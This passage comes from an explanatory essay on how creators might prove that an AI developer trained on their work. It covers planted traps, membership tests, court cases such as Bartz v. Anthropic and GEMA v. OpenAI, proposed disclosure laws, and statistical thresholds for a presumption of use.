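Training after pretraining may weaken a mark without erasing it, as it did with the invented Heritage Pie. The newsletter post *Large Language Models Memorise Their Training Data* points out that fine-tuning can even bring memorised text back. A model's refusal to recite a passage is therefore poor evidence that the passage is no longer memorised.

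Distillation is a more serious obstacle to detection because it trains a new model on another model's answers, so the new model may never process the marked page. A random string would reach the new model only if the first model wrote it, which is very unlikely in ordinary answers. An invented fact could reach it if someone asked the first model about the subject. Sander and colleagues detected a watermark in a model trained on another model's answers, but that other model had added the watermark while writing, so their experiment doesn't show whether a creator's watermark would survive two rounds of training.

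All of these losses can happen without anyone looking for a mark, but a developer who suspects that marks exist can also try to remove them. In 2024, Shilov and colleagues acknowledged that an informed and motivated developer could probably remove even varied traps. Keeping the key secret keeps the test fair, but a developer may still recognise the trap. Whether the trap is lost by accident or removed deliberately, the developer can still train on the rest of the page, so a negative result doesn't show that the developer left the page out.

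Removing a memorised text after training is harder. On Hubble's largest model, Wei and colleagues tried three "unlearning" methods, which adjust a finished model to make it forget chosen texts. None removed the chosen texts without also damaging the model's memory of similar texts it was supposed to keep. Varied copies of a trap may make removal harder still, because a model that has forgotten one version can retain much of it from the others.

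## What a positive result is worth in a dispute

If the boatbuilder's trap survives all this processing and ranks first among 1,000 strings in a new open-weight model, that is strong evidence that the developer trained the model on the string. The developer's lawyers could reply that a filter may have removed the essay around it, but few filters would keep a meaningless string and discard the prose. They could also argue, correctly, that nobody owns the copyright in 80 random characters. The boatbuilder's claim therefore has to be about the essay, with the trap only as evidence that the developer copied it.

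### What else a creator has to prove

In a United States copyright case, the claimant must own a valid copyright and show that the defendant copied protected material. Jenner & Block's *Court Decides That Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use* describes how a court applied these requirements in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, a case about an AI legal search tool. The judge decided who owned the material before considering whether Ross had copied it, and relied partly on a concession by Ross's expert.

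Ownership can be hard to prove for a large group. In a January filing in *In re Google Generative AI Copyright Litigation* (2026), lawyers opposing a class action defended expert testimony that ownership and registration raise separate questions for each work. A dataset inference result for the sailing magazine's 4,000 articles would not show who owns each article or whether it is registered. American creators also usually have to register a work before suing over it, and late registration can rule out the fixed "statutory" damages that make a small claim affordable.

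Proof of training does not defeat a fair use defence either. Richard Kadrey and the other authors who sued Meta lost in 2025, despite good evidence that it had trained Llama on their books. The judge ruled that the training was fair use but stressed that the authors had presented too little evidence of harm to the market for their books.

Creators who planted traps in their content lost on similar grounds long before generative AI. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), a telephone company had put invented entries in its directory, and a rival's directory included four of them. The US Supreme Court still ruled for the rival, because names and numbers in alphabetical order were not original enough for copyright. The lyrics site Genius later marked song lyrics with a pattern of straight and curly apostrophes that spelled "red handed" in Morse code, and found the pattern in Google's search results. Genius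 did not own the lyrics, and the courts dismissed its contract claims because they overlapped with copyright law.

### The evidence courts have used

Lawyers have used reproduced text, internal records and admissions much more than statistical tests. In its 2023 complaint against OpenAI and Microsoft, *The New York Times* included long passages from its articles that GPT-4 had reproduced. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts to get this text and had put parts of the articles in its prompts. In 2025 the judge refused to dismiss the claim that the models' outputs were too similar to the articles, but did not decide whether the evidence was sound. The case is still pending.

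A claim that survives this stage usually leads to discovery, in which each side has to hand over relevant records. OpenAI let the newspaper's lawyers search its training data on computers that OpenAI provided, which no outsider could have done. A test result may therefore be most useful for getting a case to discovery. Morgante (2025), in *Hidden Details of AI Training Data Set Creates Dilemma for Copyright Holders’ Infringement Claims*, describes the problem for creators who have too little evidence to reach discovery. In August 2025, for example, a federal judge dismissed a direct infringement claim brought by a group of authors.

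Internal records were decisive in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), the court found that Anthropic downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites, later bought and scanned millions of printed ones, and used only some of its copies for training. The judge ruled that training was fair use but did not extend this to the pirated library, which led to the settlement. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (Ertan, Böge and colleagues, 2026) points out that the decision relied on documents and admissions, not on technical analysis of the model. A membership test could not have shown that Anthropic kept books it never trained on.

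Reproduced text did lead to a ruling against a developer in *GEMA v. OpenAI*. GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, showed a Munich court that ChatGPT could reproduce the lyrics of well-known German songs. In November 2025 the court held that the model contained copies of the lyrics. It compared the outputs with the training data and ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex. The court's reasoning is essentially that of an extraction test, but without a calculated false positive rate. OpenAI has appealed.

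None of these decisions relied on a planted trap, a secret watermark or a membership test, and no court is known to have relied on one to find that a developer trained an AI model on a work. Getty's visible watermarks helped it with a separate claim under trade mark law. Judges have not rejected the statistical methods, but they have had little occasion to consider them, because the developers in the leading cases either admitted using the works or had to hand over records that showed they had.

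### Preparing a result for the other side's expert

American judges can exclude unreliable expert evidence before a jury hears it. In an earlier ruling in the Ross case, Bibas (2023) summarised the requirements as a qualified expert, a reliable method and testimony that fits the case. Judges can also consider whether a method has a known error rate. A rank test on a random trap has a known error rate, unlike a membership test on an unmarked essay.

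In the Mosaic litigation, another copyright case about language models, the defendants asked a judge to reject a witness who had used ChatGPT to decide whether a model had memorised works, according to Mealey's *Mosaic Copyright Defendants* (2026). They argued that prompting a chatbot and repeating its answers does not make someone an expert. Relying on a chatbot's statement that it "was trained on" the hull essay has the same problem, because the model can produce that statement even if it is false.

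The developer's expert will look for choices that the boatbuilder could have made after seeing the results. The boatbuilder should therefore:

- write down the score, the threshold, the models and the number of attempts before running the test;
- keep the original file behind the timestamped hash;
- report every trap, model and prompt, including the ones that produced nothing;
- save the complete prompts and answers, with the date, exact model version, settings and any search tools, because the company may withdraw the model before trial;
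- ask an independent expert to repeat the test, on a saved copy of the weights if the model is open.

A developer that learns the key to a trap can remove that trap from its future training data, so the boatbuilder should use a different trap for each group of pages and reveal only the one in dispute, along with a record of how many others there are.

Both sides can also overstate what published research shows. In *What My Privacy Papers (Don't) Have to Say About Copyright and Generative AI*, Carlini (2025) says his studies support only one conclusion in a copyright argument, that models sometimes output training data. The studies measured the minimum amount of memorisation, not the average. They don't support a developer's claim that its model never reproduces training data, or a creator's claim that it reproduced a particular essay.

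### How a developer can answer a membership test

Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, imagine a trial in which an investigator presents items that a test has flagged as training data, along with evidence that the test rarely makes mistakes. The developer then looks for closely similar items that everyone agrees were not in the training data, perhaps because they are newer than the model. If the test flags many of these too, the judge dismisses the case.

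Rezaei and Liu evaluated tests for detecting training data in image classifiers, using pictures that closely resembled training images but weren't used in training. The false positive rate on these pictures was up to several thousand times higher than on the whole dataset. For example, a 2,000-fold increase would raise a false positive rate of 0.01% to 20%. The researchers conclude that the tests can often identify a kind of picture the model has memorised, but not which picture the developer used.

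In other forensic evidence, too, the chance of a false match depends on the circumstances. DNA experts adjust the probability of a chance match for the population involved, because some genetic variants are more common in some groups than in others. Studies of matching bullets to guns found a false positive rate of 0.02% when the right gun was always among the choices, and 1.5% when it might be missing. Similarly, a test of whether a model was trained on the hull essay needs a false positive rate measured on essays about wooden hulls, not on web pages in general.

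A developer could commission 100 new hull-repair essays and run the boatbuilder's test on them. If 20 tested positive, the original result would be weak evidence. This tactic would not work against a random trap, because the boatbuilder has already compared the trap with 999 strings that were just as likely to be chosen. It would also do little against a long reproduced passage, since a model is very unlikely to reproduce an essay it was never trained on.

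Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, describe a bolder reply. The developer produces a training log that appears to show how it could have made the same model without the disputed item. Training software processes data in small batches. For each batch B it computes the gradient g(B), the direction in which changing the weights θ would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way:

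θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η · g(B)

Here η controls the size of the change. To forge the log, the developer does the following:

1. Find each batch that contains the disputed item x.
2. Search for a batch B′ without x that makes ‖g(B′) − g(B)‖² as small as possible.
3. Record B′ in the log instead of B.

Replaying a step of the forged log gives almost the same weights as the real training run produced. Kong and colleagues call such a log a "proof of repudiation". They could produce one for at least 98.8% of the training items in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 87.8% in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs.

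They argue that such a log is enough to raise reasonable doubt. But that would defeat a criminal charge, and copyright claims are normally civil cases, where a judge or jury decides what is more likely. A log showing how a developer could have built the model without a picture is poor evidence that it did, especially once the court knows that developers can forge such logs. The method also failed for unusual items, because no other batch had a similar enough effect. A random trap is very unusual text, so it might be hard to repudiate, although the experiments covered only small image classifiers.

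Ertan and colleagues examine whether a developer could avoid detection by paraphrasing content before training on it. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on paraphrases designed to keep the meaning but change as many words as possible, then ran nine membership tests on the originals. The tests did much worse than when the model was trained on the original wording. Ertan and colleagues conclude that such tests are not sufficient evidence by themselves, because a court needs a method that paraphrasing cannot defeat.

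Paraphrasing training text mainly makes a test miss works that the developer did use, which is a good reason not to treat a negative result as proof that a work wasn't used. It is a weaker objection to a positive result, also because a developer has to copy a text before paraphrasing it. A more serious objection to a positive result is that a threshold chosen for one collection may produce far more false positives on another.

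### When a model contains a copy

If a model contains a copy of the hull essay, the model itself may infringe copyright, even if nobody gets it to produce the text. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, expect American courts to decide separately for each model and work whether the model contains a copy. US law defines a copy as a material object in which a work is "fixed", or stored in a stable enough form for people to perceive or reproduce it. Under this definition, it is unclear whether model weights qualify when they produce a text on only some attempts.

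Lemley and Cooper think a court would probably find a copy of the first *Harry Potter* novel in Llama 3.1 70B, because a short prompt can make the model produce nearly the whole book the same way every time. They see no meaningful copy of *Sandman Slim*, which they could not extract. Other works fall between these two and appear only after hundreds or thousands of attempts. Lemley and Cooper think the model probably contains no copy of these works in the legal sense, because it has the ingredients for the text but puts them together only occasionally. They compare this with Microsoft Word, which can produce any novel without containing every novel.

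A result can be strong evidence that a model was trained on a work without being good evidence that the model contains a copy of it. Suppose a model completes a 50-token passage once in 1,000 attempts. That is about ten trillion times the highest rate that Cooper and colleagues found for a book the model had not been trained on, so it leaves little doubt about training. Cooper and Grimmelmann, in *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), likewise say that the probability must be high enough to rule out coincidence. Lemley and Cooper accept that as a test of memorisation but expect courts to require easier extraction before ruling that the model contains a copy.

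Which of these cases applies can depend on the extraction method. If a passage has a probability of only 0.1% but is still far more likely than any alternative, a search for the most probable text may find it with a single prompt. With better extraction methods, what looked like an occasional output could therefore count as a copy, even though the model had not changed.

If a court found that a model contains copies, every new copy of the model could be another infringement, which would affect developers that distribute their weights more than those that keep them private. The court could also order the developer to destroy the model, though Lemley and Cooper see good reasons not to. The developer could still argue that the copying was fair use, or that it was too trivial to matter because users could hardly ever get the text out of the model.

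Lemley has represented Stability AI, Meta and Anthropic in some of these cases, but had no clients as of July 2026. Lemley and Cooper would prefer a law that covered only copies that reach people, but doubt that current US law is limited to those copies. Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026) argue in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* that existing law already allows courts to treat the two questions separately. They also observe that the Munich court relied heavily on computer science research, while the London court in the Getty case relied on expert testimony. The two courts reached opposite conclusions about whether a model contains copies, but they considered different models, media and evidence.

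### Rules that require developers to disclose training data

A developer can search its own training data far more easily than a creator can test the finished model. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The rule has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Under the European Commission's template, they must list the main datasets and, for scraped material, the largest 10% of domains by the amount of content taken. Smaller companies can list fewer. The boatbuilder might find the site's domain on such a list, but the list wouldn't name the hull essay. If the domain is missing, the developer may still have used the site, or another site's copy of the essay.

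California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems to publicly describe their training data. The California Senate Judiciary Committee describes this as a high-level summary that includes whether the datasets contain copyrighted material. A model trained on much of the web almost certainly used copyrighted material, so the summary is little help to the boatbuilder.

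The June 2026 version of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2026) would have gone further by letting the owner of a registered work ask a developer whether it had used that work. The developer would have had 30 days to search its datasets, including for cropped, resized or slightly altered copies, and send the owner a list of matches. After that, each day without an answer would have counted as a separate violation, with damages of at least $1,000, although the developer would have had 30 days to correct the problem before the owner could sue. The bill exempted models trained only on public datasets, which creators can search themselves.

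Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Mullin argues in *California's AB 412 Still Demands Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) that developers could not comply with the bill. The US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of copyrighted works, and some owners register a work without making a sample public. Web pages often don't show who owns their text or pictures. Mullin also warns that large companies could afford the lawyers and compliance staff, while small developers might give up. BSA, a software industry group, makes a similar objection in *AB 412 Asks Every Company That Uses AI to Answer an Impossible Question* (2026) on behalf of companies that use AI for ordinary business tasks.

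These objections are only partly convincing against the June version. It would have required developers to search only the records they held, and only for works that owners asked about, not to check all their data against the Copyright Office's records. However, the bill said that owners did not have to supply a copy in a form suitable for training, so a developer might have received a registration number with no text or picture to search for. A secure system for submitting digital fingerprints could have helped, but the bill did not set one up.

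A committee held the bill back on 13 August 2026, and WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) notes that the legislative session ended on 31 August. Supporters would have to introduce a new bill.

The TRAIN Act, a bill in the US Congress that has not become law, would let a copyright owner subpoena a developer's training records if they believe in good faith that the developer used their work. If the developer did not comply, courts would presume that it had copied the work unless it proved otherwise. Under such a rule, a modest test result could support the owner's good-faith belief, and the developer's records would then provide the proof.

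### How a presumption of use changes the accuracy a test needs

Some European proposals would make developers disprove use. In March 2026 the European Parliament called for a rebuttable presumption of use where developers don't meet transparency duties, but its resolution isn't binding. A French Senate bill introduced in December 2025 would also create a rebuttable presumption if some indication from the system's development, deployment or output made it plausible that the developer used the work.

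The effect on testing is easiest to see with odds. A positive result multiplies the odds that a developer used the work by the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. If π is the probability before the test and q is the probability that the creator needs to reach, the test must satisfy:

TPR / FPR ≥ [q / (1 − q)] · [(1 − π) / π]

Courts don't set numerical thresholds for plausibility, but suppose 20% is enough to trigger a presumption, compared with 50% for showing that use is more likely than not:

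| Probability before the test | TPR / FPR needed to reach 50% | TPR / FPR needed to reach 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 25 |
| 5% | 19 | 4.8 |
| 20% | 4 | 1 (no test needed) |

In Banaei and colleagues' experiment on OLMo, the ratio was only 1.6 for the best test without a reference model and 3.8 with a near-ideal one. Neither ratio would be enough if the starting probability were 5%, even with the presumption. If it were 20%, the boatbuilder would not need a test at all, and a record of the page in a dataset the developer is known to have used might be enough.

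A lower threshold also means more false accusations. Suppose 1,000 creators test their work, a developer used 50 of the works, and the test has a true positive rate of 24% and a false positive rate of 5%. The test would correctly flag 12 works and wrongly flag about 48. If all 60 creators could rely on the presumption, the developer would have to disprove about 48 false claims. That may be reasonable if the developer can search its data in minutes, but it is much less reasonable if the developer is small and didn't keep the data or built on someone else's model. Even a creator who benefits from the presumption has to address ownership, permission and any copyright exceptions.

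A developer would also need a credible way to show that it did not use a work. An independent expert could search its stored datasets, but would need assurance that they were complete. Ordinary training logs can't provide this because they can be forged, as Kong and colleagues showed. A cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof can show, without revealing the data, that a developer trained a model on a fixed dataset. A 2024 system called Kaizen did this for an image classifier with about 10 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than a typical large language model. Even if the method worked at full scale, the developer would still have to prove that the dataset contained neither the hull essay nor any altered copy of it.
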